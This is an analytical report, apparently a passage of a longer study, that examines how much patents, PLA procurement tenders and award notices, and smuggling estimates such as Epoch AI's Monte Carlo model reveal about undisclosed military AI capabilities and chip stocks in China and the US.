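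The filings were more specific about purpose. Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research, described using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions against "low, slow, small" targets. The military uses that term for drones and light aircraft. Two dozen of the patents and tenders concerned drones that recognise and follow targets or fly in formation with little human control.

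Reuters warned that patents do not necessarily indicate working technology, and it could not establish whether all the products existed. It also could not verify a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Even if the claim is accurate, being 3,600 times faster does not show that the system's assessments were any good.

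The applicants were also mostly academics, who have reasons to publish. Their filings show what some parts of the Chinese military research system are willing to put in a public database. A covert programme would presumably not file there, and China has a separate system for inventions its military wants to keep secret.

### What stays unpublished

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its priority date. In early December 2026, outsiders can therefore expect to see applications with priority dates up to about June 2025, but few later ones. This delay is much longer than the lead undisclosed models have had over public ones, which the America First Policy Institute put at about two months. If a developer filed an application on the day it finished a model and released the model two months later, the application would normally appear 16 months after the release.

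The delay also affects annual figures. In July 2026, IFI CLAIMS gave figures for applications filed in 2025, but patent offices would not yet have published most applications with priority dates after January 2025. Its figures probably cover applications published in 2025, many of which date from 2023 and 2024.

Some filings appear sooner. Applicants in China can ask for early publication, which would explain how Reuters could read a June 2025 filing by October. The US patent office publishes a patent when it grants it, which occasionally happens within 18 months.

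Some patent applications become public late or never. An American applicant who promises not to seek protection abroad can ask the US patent office not to publish the application, which then becomes public only if the office grants the patent. More than a dozen of the patents that OpenAI filed itself have numbers ending in B1, the suffix for US patents that the office did not first publish as applications. Some of these may result from such requests, while others may have been granted before the application was due to be published.

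The US patent office must also impose a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security, and it cannot grant the patent while the order is in force, according to a November 2025 Federal Register notice. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 orders were active, about 12% more than in 2017. A breakdown obtained by the Federation of American Scientists shows that the office started that earlier year with 5,680 orders, added 132 and rescinded 28, which left 5,784. Of the new orders, 39 applied to private inventors whose work the government had no property interest in. Most orders stay in force year after year, so the total mostly reflects old decisions. It also doesn't show how many orders concern AI.

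In China, inventions that matter to national defence can go to a separate office, which examines them in secret. Under the 2004 regulation, available through WIPO, the public patent bulletin gives only the number, filing date and grant date of each defence patent it announces. The office prints the subject and claims in an internal bulletin, which is a state secret. Outsiders can therefore count the announced patents and see how long each one took to be granted, but they can't guess its technical class from neighbouring entries, as readers of the Soviet bulletin could.

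The defence office also sends someone to look through ordinary applications, and can move one into the secret system if the civilian office agrees. Top-secret inventions cannot receive even a defence patent, so they leave no entry, as was also the case in the Soviet system.

### The patents China declassified

In 2017 the Chinese military declassified about 3,000 defence patents and published 2,346 of them, the first release since it began registering such patents in 1985 (China Daily, *PLA patents declassified for civilian use*). Each entry listed the inventor and their employer, the filing and approval dates, and the invention's purpose. The military wanted civilian companies to use the technology. The release was part of a wider policy of civil–military integration, which *Emerging technology dominance* (Nouwens and Legarda, 2018) describes as a way for China to develop advanced technologies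 with both civilian and military uses.

The same two researchers studied who owned the released patents, how old they were, how long approval had taken and whether they were still valid. *What does China’s declassification of patents reveal about its defence strategy?* (2018), a summary of their work, reports that the patents mainly concerned air, space and missile technology. Some dated from the late 1980s and others from as recently as 2016.

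A second release followed in April 2018, with 4,038 patents that the military had approved in the previous three years. They covered materials, measurement and testing, radar, satellite navigation and telecommunications, according to DefenseMirror's *China Offers 4038 Military Patents for Civilian Use* (2018). None of these accounts lists AI among the main fields.

The Chinese military may have had many secret AI patents that it did not release. It released patents that it thought civilians could use and that no longer needed protection, so they are not a roughly random sample, as Allied analysts could assume captured German tanks were. The releases are better evidence of what had stopped being sensitive by 2018 than of what was still secret.

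### Patents held by frontier developers

The leading AI companies are a good test of the method because outsiders know roughly how capable their released models are and can compare this with what the companies had patented. The table combines IFI CLAIMS's count of US applications with patent family counts from PatentVest and, for Google's parent company Alphabet, from Mondaq.

| Developer | US AI applications, 2025 | Patent families held, 2026 |
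|---|---|---|
| Google | 671 | 1,083 (Alphabet, generative AI only) |
| OpenAI | 27 | 69 |
| Anthropic | 7 | about 17 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |

Google's figures cover the whole company and don't separate out its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Anthropic filed only about one of its 17 patent families itself and bought nearly all the rest, some of which originally belonged to IBM. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* lists 61 patents for the company, but it too counts documents instead of families. DeepSeek's zero comes from a search of patent databases, which might miss filings in the name of an affiliate such as High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company.

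Chinese developers vary as much as American ones in how much they patent. Tencent and Baidu are among the largest holders of generative AI patents in the world. Alibaba, which makes the widely used Qwen models, had only four US applications in IFI CLAIMS's 2025 count, though Chinese companies file mostly in China.

Ranking companies by patents would have given a badly wrong picture of their AI capabilities. In February 2024, almost a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, Axios' *IBM tops list of AI-related patent applications* (2024) reported that IBM led with 1,591 US applications over five years. IFI CLAIMS had found one application from OpenAI. SoftBank now holds more generative AI patents than anyone else, but it is better known for investing in OpenAI than for its own models.

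OpenAI's record suggests that a single patent filing rarely gives early notice of a new capability. Four of its patents on video generation have a priority date of 14 February 2024, the day before it announced its video model Sora. With the normal publication delay, the public could first read them in August 2025. OpenAI filed the patent on Canvas, its writing tool, three days before launch. The earliest priority date in its portfolio is only months before it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

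Lawyers file shortly before a launch because, in many countries, inventors lose the right to a patent if they show the invention in public before filing. An analyst can therefore use priority dates to work out afterwards when a product was nearly ready, but not to predict when one will be.

The patent most likely to have given early notice of an AI capability is one that OpenAI filed in April 2023 on training a model to operate a computer. A small model first learns from labelled video which keystrokes and clicks produced each change on the screen. It then labels a huge amount of ordinary internet video, which is used to train a second model. Someone who read the patent when it came out could have guessed that OpenAI was interested in agents like Operator, the web-browsing agent it released in January 2025. But the patent added little to what OpenAI researchers had published in June 2022,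 when they described a very similar method for a model that learned to play Minecraft from online videos.

Google's patent on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a similar case. Google first filed for it in May 2017, and its researchers published their paper that June, long before the patent office published anything about it. Few readers of either the patent or the paper could have foreseen ChatGPT.

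### Why developers keep training methods secret

PatentVest read all of OpenAI's patents and found that they mostly cover features customers can see, such as editing tools, video generation and agents that click around a screen. One even claims the 50% discount OpenAI gives on repeated input. PatentVest also says that no patent covers a model's architecture, its pretraining recipe or a method for making it behave well. That seems too strong, because PatentVest's own table lists six filings under training, scaling and safety. Six is still a small number for a company whose main business is training models.

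Anyone who uses a product can copy its visible features, so those features are worth patenting. Training happens on the developer's own servers, where rivals cannot watch. To patent a training method, the developer would have to explain it to rivals, and would then have trouble finding out whether they were using it. IPWatchdog advises companies to consider trade secrecy for inventions like this, which competitors cannot easily reverse engineer.

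Companies also have legal reasons to keep AI methods secret rather than patent them. Mondaq's *Patents Or Trade Secrets?* explains that US law generally does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and that it is still unclear when a use of machine learning counts as one. A US appeals court has ruled that an AI system cannot be the sole inventor, but how much a human must contribute is unsettled, which is a growing problem for companies that use their own models in research. Patents can also take years to obtain, by which time a training method may be obsolete. A trade secret needs no examination, but the company has to take reasonable steps to protect it.

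However, a company may have no patent on a method because it published the method instead of keeping it secret. OpenAI published its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and its research on how models improve with size. Once a method is public, no one, including OpenAI, can patent it. An analyst who finds no patents on a subject has to check the scientific literature before concluding that a company is hiding something.

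Secrecy doesn't protect a developer against a rival who discovers the same method independently, and a secret that gets out, for instance when an engineer changes jobs, is lost for good. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets. The complaints are usually public, so outsiders can learn from them which areas of work a company considers valuable, even though its lawyers black out the methods.

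## What do military tenders and contract awards reveal?

An army that buys from outside suppliers has to tell them what it wants, usually in a request for proposal (RFP), a published invitation to bid for a contract. After choosing a supplier, it may publish a contract award notice with the winner's name and often the price. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have posted thousands of both documents online, and researchers have used them to study what the PLA wants from AI and which suppliers sell it AI.

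### From a request to a working system

A request for proposals shows what a military wants, and an award notice shows which supplier it chose. Neither shows that the supplier delivered anything or that the product works.

Some purchases become public even earlier, when the buyer announces its plans. On 22 January 2025 the logistics department of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, announced that it intended to buy a server with eight H100 chips, according to Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted Nvidia AI Chips*. An RFP then normally sets out the technical requirements and the deadline. After the award, the supplier still has to find and deliver the goods, and a unit has to put them to use, but public records rarely cover these steps.

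Many attempted purchases fail. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the PLA's cyber force, had more trouble getting American chips after the United States tightened its export controls in 2022 and 2023. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that the institute had to relist some failed tenders in another form. An analyst who counts tenders may therefore count the same purchase twice. A shortage can even increase the number of tenders while reducing the number of chips delivered.

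Award notices can mislead too, because a company that resells chips may win a contract to supply something else. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* compared Nvidia's list of partner companies with Chinese procurement records. It found that at least 23 of Nvidia's more than 120 Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States has blacklisted for their military ties. But the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and one partner, Shandong Yiran, said that none of its military contracts did.

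### Who wins the contracts

The largest public study of Chinese award notices is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winning organisations, and looked up the websites and business registrations of the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

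The researchers first searched for AI-related notices using a long list of Chinese keywords. They then classified each notice twice, once by the words in its title and once with a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. When the two results differed, a person read the notice and decided.

Their definition of AI is very broad. It covers any non-medical purchase that "may involve" developing or using AI, as well as drones, specialised chips and data collection. The title keywords include "data", "server" and "simulation", so some of these contracts may be for ordinary computing. As with patents, a narrower definition would give a smaller count.

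The contracts are mostly small. The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. If we assume for illustration that China spends $300 billion a year on its military, the total is less than 0.1% of two years' spending. The table covers the 338 repeat winners.

| Type of supplier | Number | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
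| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

State-owned defence companies still win the most money from Chinese military AI contracts. One of them, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90 contracts, more than any other company. But companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than any other group, and two-thirds of these companies were less than 15 years old. McFaul and colleagues conclude that newer, civilian suppliers now matter to Chinese military AI. However, they relied on what companies report about themselves, and they expect that many in this group have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

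They also found that all three groups won just over 60% of the contracts they bid for, and suggest that state-owned companies face more competition than people had thought. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The success rates are high partly because each notice lists at most three bidders and the comparison includes only organisations that had already won at least twice.

The number of notices published between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20% (the study gives 16%). Their total value rose by 12.5%. The PLA may well have been buying more AI, but the figures would look the same if it had bought as much as before and published notices for more of its purchases.

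Award notices contain little technical detail. For example, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". An analyst can learn from this only that the university works on algorithms for the military, which was already known. The technical details are in the requests for proposals (RFPs).

### What the PLA asks for

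A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), used similar methods to select more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from the same two years. A language model translated them into English and extracted the main details, and the researchers then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and mostly left robots, satellites and chips for later work.

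The PLA's requests for proposals (RFPs) covered every domain of warfare. The PLA wanted software that predicts political events from news and social media, and a system that controls more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. It also wanted a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Many RFPs concerned finding ships and submarines, which fits China's known worries about the US Navy.

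A single requirement can show what a purchase is for. The New York Times reports that in January 2024 a PLA cyber unit asked for four servers with Nvidia A100 chips and required that they run hashcat, a password-cracking tool. Requests for proposals about space were less clear. They were short, and Probasco and colleagues often could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese word for "target" was also ambiguous, since it can mean an object that someone is only observing.

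The study doesn't count RFPs by topic, because many are vague and others cover several tasks. It can therefore show that the PLA asked for deepfake systems, but not whether they were a large or small part of what it wanted.

Most of the RFPs had relatively small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was trying out prototypes and did not expect much from any one of them. A supplier with half a year and a few hundred thousand dollars can connect an existing model to a military database, but it can't train a frontier model or develop a new kind of sonar. The deadlines are therefore useful mainly for ruling out more ambitious work under these contracts.

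The numbers in an RFP are targets the buyer hopes to meet. One RFP called for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and the winning product may have fallen far short. A request can also be evidence of a weakness, since a navy that could already track submarines well would have less reason to ask for help. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how well any of the systems performed, and left the question of adoption to other research.

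Analysts need other evidence to learn how a military uses what it buys. McFaul and colleagues describe one case where such evidence exists. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that reports no state ownership, sold its TB-001 to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. An award notice might have revealed the sale, but not how the Rocket Force used the drone.

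### Requests for American chips

In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick, two of the CSET researchers, published evidence from PLA documents on the chips behind these projects. Their article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, argues for tighter controls and appeared two days before a US House committee was due to discuss them.

In one clear example from May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which require a US licence for export to China. The laboratory wanted to use them with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics.

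Sixteen H100s are plenty for running these models. The larger one has about 70 billion parameters, the numerical values adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold the model. With sixteen, the laboratory could run several copies or adapt the models to its own data, but it could not train a frontier model from scratch in a useful amount of time.

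Other requests are harder to convert into a number of chips. A July 2025 RFP was for a server with Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A year earlier, a PLA unit wanted to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. About 1,140 processor cores would deliver that in a year, and a large computing centre has far more. Supercomputing centres usually count core hours on ordinary processors, so the figure is also little help in estimating how many AI chips the unit wanted.

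McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for proposals for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they say they cannot determine from these documents the scale of the PLA's use of American chips.

A larger collection, analysed by the data company WireScreen, has the same limit. It contains more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a specific chip model. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts 177 records for the A100, 70 for the A800, 58 for the H100 and 17 for the H800. One record can cover a single server or a whole cluster, so these counts don't show how many chips were involved. The largest contract was worth about $55 million, equal to a tenth of the combined value of all the priced contracts in CSET's award study. It was for a cluster of 474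 machines at the military's National University of Defense Technology.

Contract prices are also an unreliable guide to how many chips a military has bought. In late 2022, a PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a $354,000 contract that included four Nvidia workstations. The contract was mainly for construction, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, so dividing its value by the price of a chip would give a meaningless number.

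The title of WireScreen's report says that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, and John Costello, who wrote it, told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. These claims go further than the records, which show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips but not that they delivered them. Some of the chips very probably arrived, since it would be surprising if every deal had failed, but nobody can say what share.

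A Chinese university with deep ties to the PLA bought Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records reported in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

### Orders for tools built on DeepSeek

The PLA can also benefit from American chips without buying any. McFaul and Bresnick point out that it orders tools built on Chinese commercial models, many of which were trained on American hardware. In March 2025, for instance, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a training ground for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack".

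Cheung and Lau (2025) looked at this kind of order more closely in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study from the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington. They found dozens of documents on a PLA procurement platform over six months that specified tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computing equipment relies mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips.

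Dozens of documents are a small share of what the platform posts. It publishes around 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months, so even 100 documents about DeepSeek would be one in 45,000. Searching only for DeepSeek also can't show how popular it is compared with other models. Reuters provides a rough comparison from its review of patents and tenders. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, the Taipei Times reported. Reuters could not verify all of the several hundred tenders that Jamestown had analysed.

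Cheung and Lau suggest that the PLA gives large orders to a private company because its traditional suppliers can't meet the demand. This is possible, but those suppliers may also be doing similar work under contracts the PLA does not publish.

Cheung and Lau also read what Chinese military researchers write about DeepSeek, some of which is sceptical. For example, experts at a PLA artillery academy reported that one version sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau describe adoption as still at an early stage.

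If the PLA mostly builds on public models, outsiders can learn more about its language technology by testing those models than by reading the tenders. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and measure what they can do. The tenders show what the PLA wants to use them for. This approach works only for public projects, because a classified one could use a different model.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia says these findings don't matter much. A spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. The company called it "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen" second-hand chips, and said that China has more than enough domestic chips for every military application. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that, for security reasons, the PLA can't rely on American chips.

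Nvidia is right that nobody could train a frontier model on the chips in these requests, but a few servers are enough to adapt an existing model for military research or to crack passwords. The laboratory that requested sixteen H100s did not request them to train a frontier model.

"A few dozen" also looks too low, at least for what the PLA has asked for. Just three of its hundreds of requests, for the sixteen H100s, the logistics department's eight and the cyber unit's four A100 servers, come to 56 chips if each of those servers holds the usual eight. Nvidia says it cannot track resales of its products, so it can't know how many chips arrived any better than CSET can.

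It is less clear whether China has enough chips of its own. Jamestown's evidence on Huawei hardware supports Nvidia on this point, and CSET found many documents that required domestic technology. However, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a US congressional commission said in November 2026 that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons and that Chinese processors still lagged behind American ones. It would be odd for military buyers to keep asking for Nvidia's chips by name if domestic ones were just as good. But they may be used to Nvidia's software, or, as The New York Times suggests, some may want to take the chips apart to look for weaknesses.

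Both sides also have a stake in the argument. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and the CSET researchers were making a case for export controls.

### What the PLA does not publish

All of these studies miss classified purchases, and outsiders don't know what share of the PLA's AI spending they make up. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapon system among their 9,000 RFPs. The PLA has usually bought such systems directly from state-owned companies, without open competition.

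The RFPs that the PLA does publish are often surprisingly open about sensitive subjects such as tracking satellites. Probasco and colleagues think that the PLA is trying to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry. If so, the public requests lean towards things that such companies can supply, like software, cameras and small drones, and aren't good evidence that the PLA cares more about these than about missiles. Many of the RFPs also exclude newer companies by requiring bidders to have been in business for at least three years.

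Successful projects may also disappear from public records. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract can later win contracts that the PLA offers only by invitation or to a single supplier. The public record would then contain many early experiments and few of the systems that grew out of them. When public requests for a technology stop, the PLA may have abandoned the technology or found a supplier it likes.

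Some published notices leave out the purchaser's name, which The Wire China says generally points to a sensitive state organisation. Most of those it reviewed did not say what the goods were for. Other researchers can't check much of CSET's evidence, because the RFPs are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

A covert programme to train a frontier model would probably leave no trace in these datasets. It would need far more chips than any request described here covers, and a state that wanted to hide it could buy them through a commercial company or a classified contract. Finding no such programme in public tenders is therefore only very weak evidence that none exists.

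### Reading American records the same way

The Pentagon also publishes requests, so a Chinese analyst could study the US military with the same methods and would have more to read. In April 2025, for instance, the US Navy described a project called "Virtual Agent for Data Fusion and Understanding", which Probasco and colleagues cite as a parallel to the PLA's requests for tracking ships.

American award notices can show how much money the government has committed, which may be far less than the announced maximum. In June 2025 the Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million for prototypes of frontier AI, but it committed only about $2 million at the start. Analysts can see whether a project grew or stalled by checking federal spending databases, which list later commitments after a delay of about 90 days for defence contracts. Steady payments over several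 years suggest that the military is getting something it wants, although they don't show how well it works.

Budget documents show plans further ahead than tenders and contract awards do. Each year the Pentagon sends Congress a description of its research programmes, with past spending and plans for the next year. Chinese award notices contain nothing equivalent. The Pentagon's testing office and congressional auditors also publish reports on whether major systems work, so analysts can trace some unclassified programmes from the budget request to the finished system.

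The gaps are much the same as in China. Classified contracts are missing from the public databases, and secret programmes appear in the budget as lump sums or under uninformative names. An analyst who searched the budget for "artificial intelligence" would also miss AI inside larger programmes, such as the software of a fighter aircraft, and would pick up projects labelled that way mainly to attract funding.

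Military tenders and contract awards reveal very little about undisclosed models. The announcement of OpenAI's agreement did not say which models the military would use, or whether they would be better than those the public could already buy.

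## How are undeclared chip stocks estimated?

Public tenders show only the chips that buyers ask for openly. Many of the restricted chips in China probably went to companies that publish no tenders, through smugglers who tried to leave no record. Analysts therefore have to estimate the national total from detected smuggling cases and what sellers have told reporters.

The main public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It covers AI chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025 in breach of US export controls. It leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which US rules generally allow. Each tightening of the controls, including the licence requirement that the United States added for the H20 in April 2025, gave Chinese buyers more reason to smuggle.

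Epoch AI's median estimate of the AI compute smuggled into China is 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, China would have obtained more compute from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

### Counting at both ends of the route

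A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI calls the first step diversion and the second resale. It estimates the smuggled total separately from each step, and the two estimates would match if both were perfect.

To estimate diversion, the researchers listed cases from indictments and press investigations. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that compute: one involving servers made by the California company Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and one involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100e). The other ten are much smaller, and the smallest involves a college student with six A100s.

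Some of the listed allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so the model discounts all the cases for inaccurate reporting, keeping about 80% of the total in a typical run. It also sets separate ranges for the two largest cases, assuming that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers and between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Because the list leaves out undetected smuggling, the model then divides the result by a detection rate, the share of all diverted compute that has come to light.

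None of these inputs has a known value, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks a random value for each input from the range the researchers consider plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. For illustration, one run might draw $2 billion of Supermicro servers, 10,000 Megaspeed chips, 85% for the accuracy of the reports and 40% for the detection rate, giving a total of about 350,000 H100e. If the next run changed only the detection rate, to 15%, the total would be about 940,000. Half of the totals fall below the median, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The diversion-side estimate has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

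The interval reflects how unsure the researchers are about their inputs. If they chose a range badly, running the simulation more times would not correct the error.

The resale estimate starts from the sellers in China, who are fairly easy to find because Chinese law lets them sell these chips. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000. The model multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

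Values near the middle of these ranges, about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, would give 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a vendor. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of the chips pass through vendors, which raises this rough total to 146,000. But the top of the range for sales per vendor is almost 60 times the bottom, and the range is based on what grey-market traders told journalists. Traders may exaggerate their sales to attract customers or understate them to avoid attention.

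The researchers also had to decide how closely vendors' sales move together. Assuming that each vendor's sales vary independently would make the total look far too certain, because good and bad years would mostly cancel out, while assuming that all vendors sold the same unknown amount would make it look too uncertain. The model therefore uses one random factor for the whole market and another for each vendor.

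There was less reporting on vendors in 2025, so the model uses a wider range for their number, from 20 to 200. It also allows for larger sellers during the months when the H20 needed a licence, a period in which the Financial Times had reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips. The resale estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

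Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion because it rests on specific cases. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval, and its lower end of 290,000 is higher than both of theirs. The narrower interval would be justified if the errors on the two sides were unrelated. However, five cases appear in both lists, and the chips the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may include some of the same Supermicro servers. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the combined interval suggests.

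### What share of smuggling comes to light?

The detection rate affects the diversion estimate more than any other input. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25% and a 90% range from 10% to 80%, though a footnote in its report gives the upper end as 60%. The model's medians imply that the known cases contain roughly 130,000 H100e after all the discounts.

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (illustration) |
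|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
| 25% | 520,000 H100e |
| 80% | about 160,000 H100e |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate on other hidden crimes, citing detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling, because an investigator who catches a fraudulent company can go back through its records and uncover earlier deals. That seems right, but the rates for tax evasion and fraud are also estimates, since undetected cases can't be counted directly.

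A detection rate of 25% means that for every smuggled chip in a known case, there are three in cases nobody has found. Since two large operations make up most of the known total, the undetected chips would amount to about six more operations of that size, or a great many small ones. It is hard to believe that six more went unnoticed if large operations attract more attention. Megaspeed, for instance, was Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia. If investigators catch large operations more often than small ones, they have found a larger share of the chips than of the smugglers, and the true total would be towards the lower end of the range.

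However, new cases have kept appearing since April. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* mentions the arrest of another technology executive in California in a case involving $300 million worth of Nvidia servers, and the indictment of nine more people in Taiwan over smuggled B300 chips. Any of those shipments made before 2026 belong to the part of the total that Epoch AI had to guess.

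World supply doesn't give a useful upper limit on undeclared stocks, because Epoch AI has yet to link about 4.5 million frontier AI chips to an owner. That is nearly ten times its median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips.

### Earlier estimates, and a much lower one

Two earlier estimates were slightly lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended their work to 2025. The table gives the medians or central estimates from Epoch AI's comparison.

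| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total for the two years is 23% higher than the earlier totals in chips but 47% higher in H100e, so about half the H100e difference comes from the assumed mix of chip models. Epoch AI thinks that smugglers brought in more H100s and H200s and fewer old A100s in 2024 than CNAS assumed, and that about half of the smuggled chips in 2025 were Blackwells, Nvidia's newer generation. One B200, an early Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e, so an analyst who counted the chips exactly could still be far off on total compute.

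The three estimates agree partly because they share a method and data. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure. Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model from CNAS, along with the ranges for the number of vendors in 2024 and for sales per vendor. All three estimates rely on a handful of newspaper investigations, so if The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times misjudged the Chinese market in 2024, all three are wrong in the same direction. Only the diversion part of Epoch AI's model is based mostly on new evidence.

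In July 2025, American officials believed that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, far fewer than the 66,000 at which Epoch AI's interval for 2024 alone begins. The officials' figure comes from RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg had found Chinese plans to install 115,000 such chips in desert data centres, mostly in Xinjiang, but people familiar with the US investigations doubted that any network could smuggle so many.

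The officials' figure now looks too low. Prosecutors later alleged that smugglers sent $510 million of Supermicro servers to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. At about $31,000 a chip, the average price in Epoch AI's list, that is roughly 16,000 chips from one scheme. The officials may have been counting only chips they could document.

Counts of documented shipments are far lower still. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price the 50 shipments would contain around 450 chips, a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. The two numbers are compatible, since smugglers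 mislabel their goods and C4ADS counted only what it could identify. But the gap means that nearly all of Epoch AI's estimate rests on allegations and assumptions.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

An investigator who knows how many chips a company has received can estimate undeclared stocks more directly, by subtracting the chips the company has lawfully sold or sent elsewhere and comparing the result with the number on site. Auditors do this with warehouse stock, and nuclear inspectors do it with uranium.

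Megaspeed rents out Nvidia hardware from data centres in Southeast Asia. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites that were equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, uncounted.

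There are several innocent explanations. Some chips may have been waiting for installation, and Senator Tom Cotton's office describes a Malaysian data centre where US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes. Others may have been at sites Nvidia did not visit, or Megaspeed may have sold some lawfully to a company outside China. The import figure could also be wrong. It comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator, so a server moved between the two countries might appear twice. But the figure is also a minimum, so the real gap could be larger.

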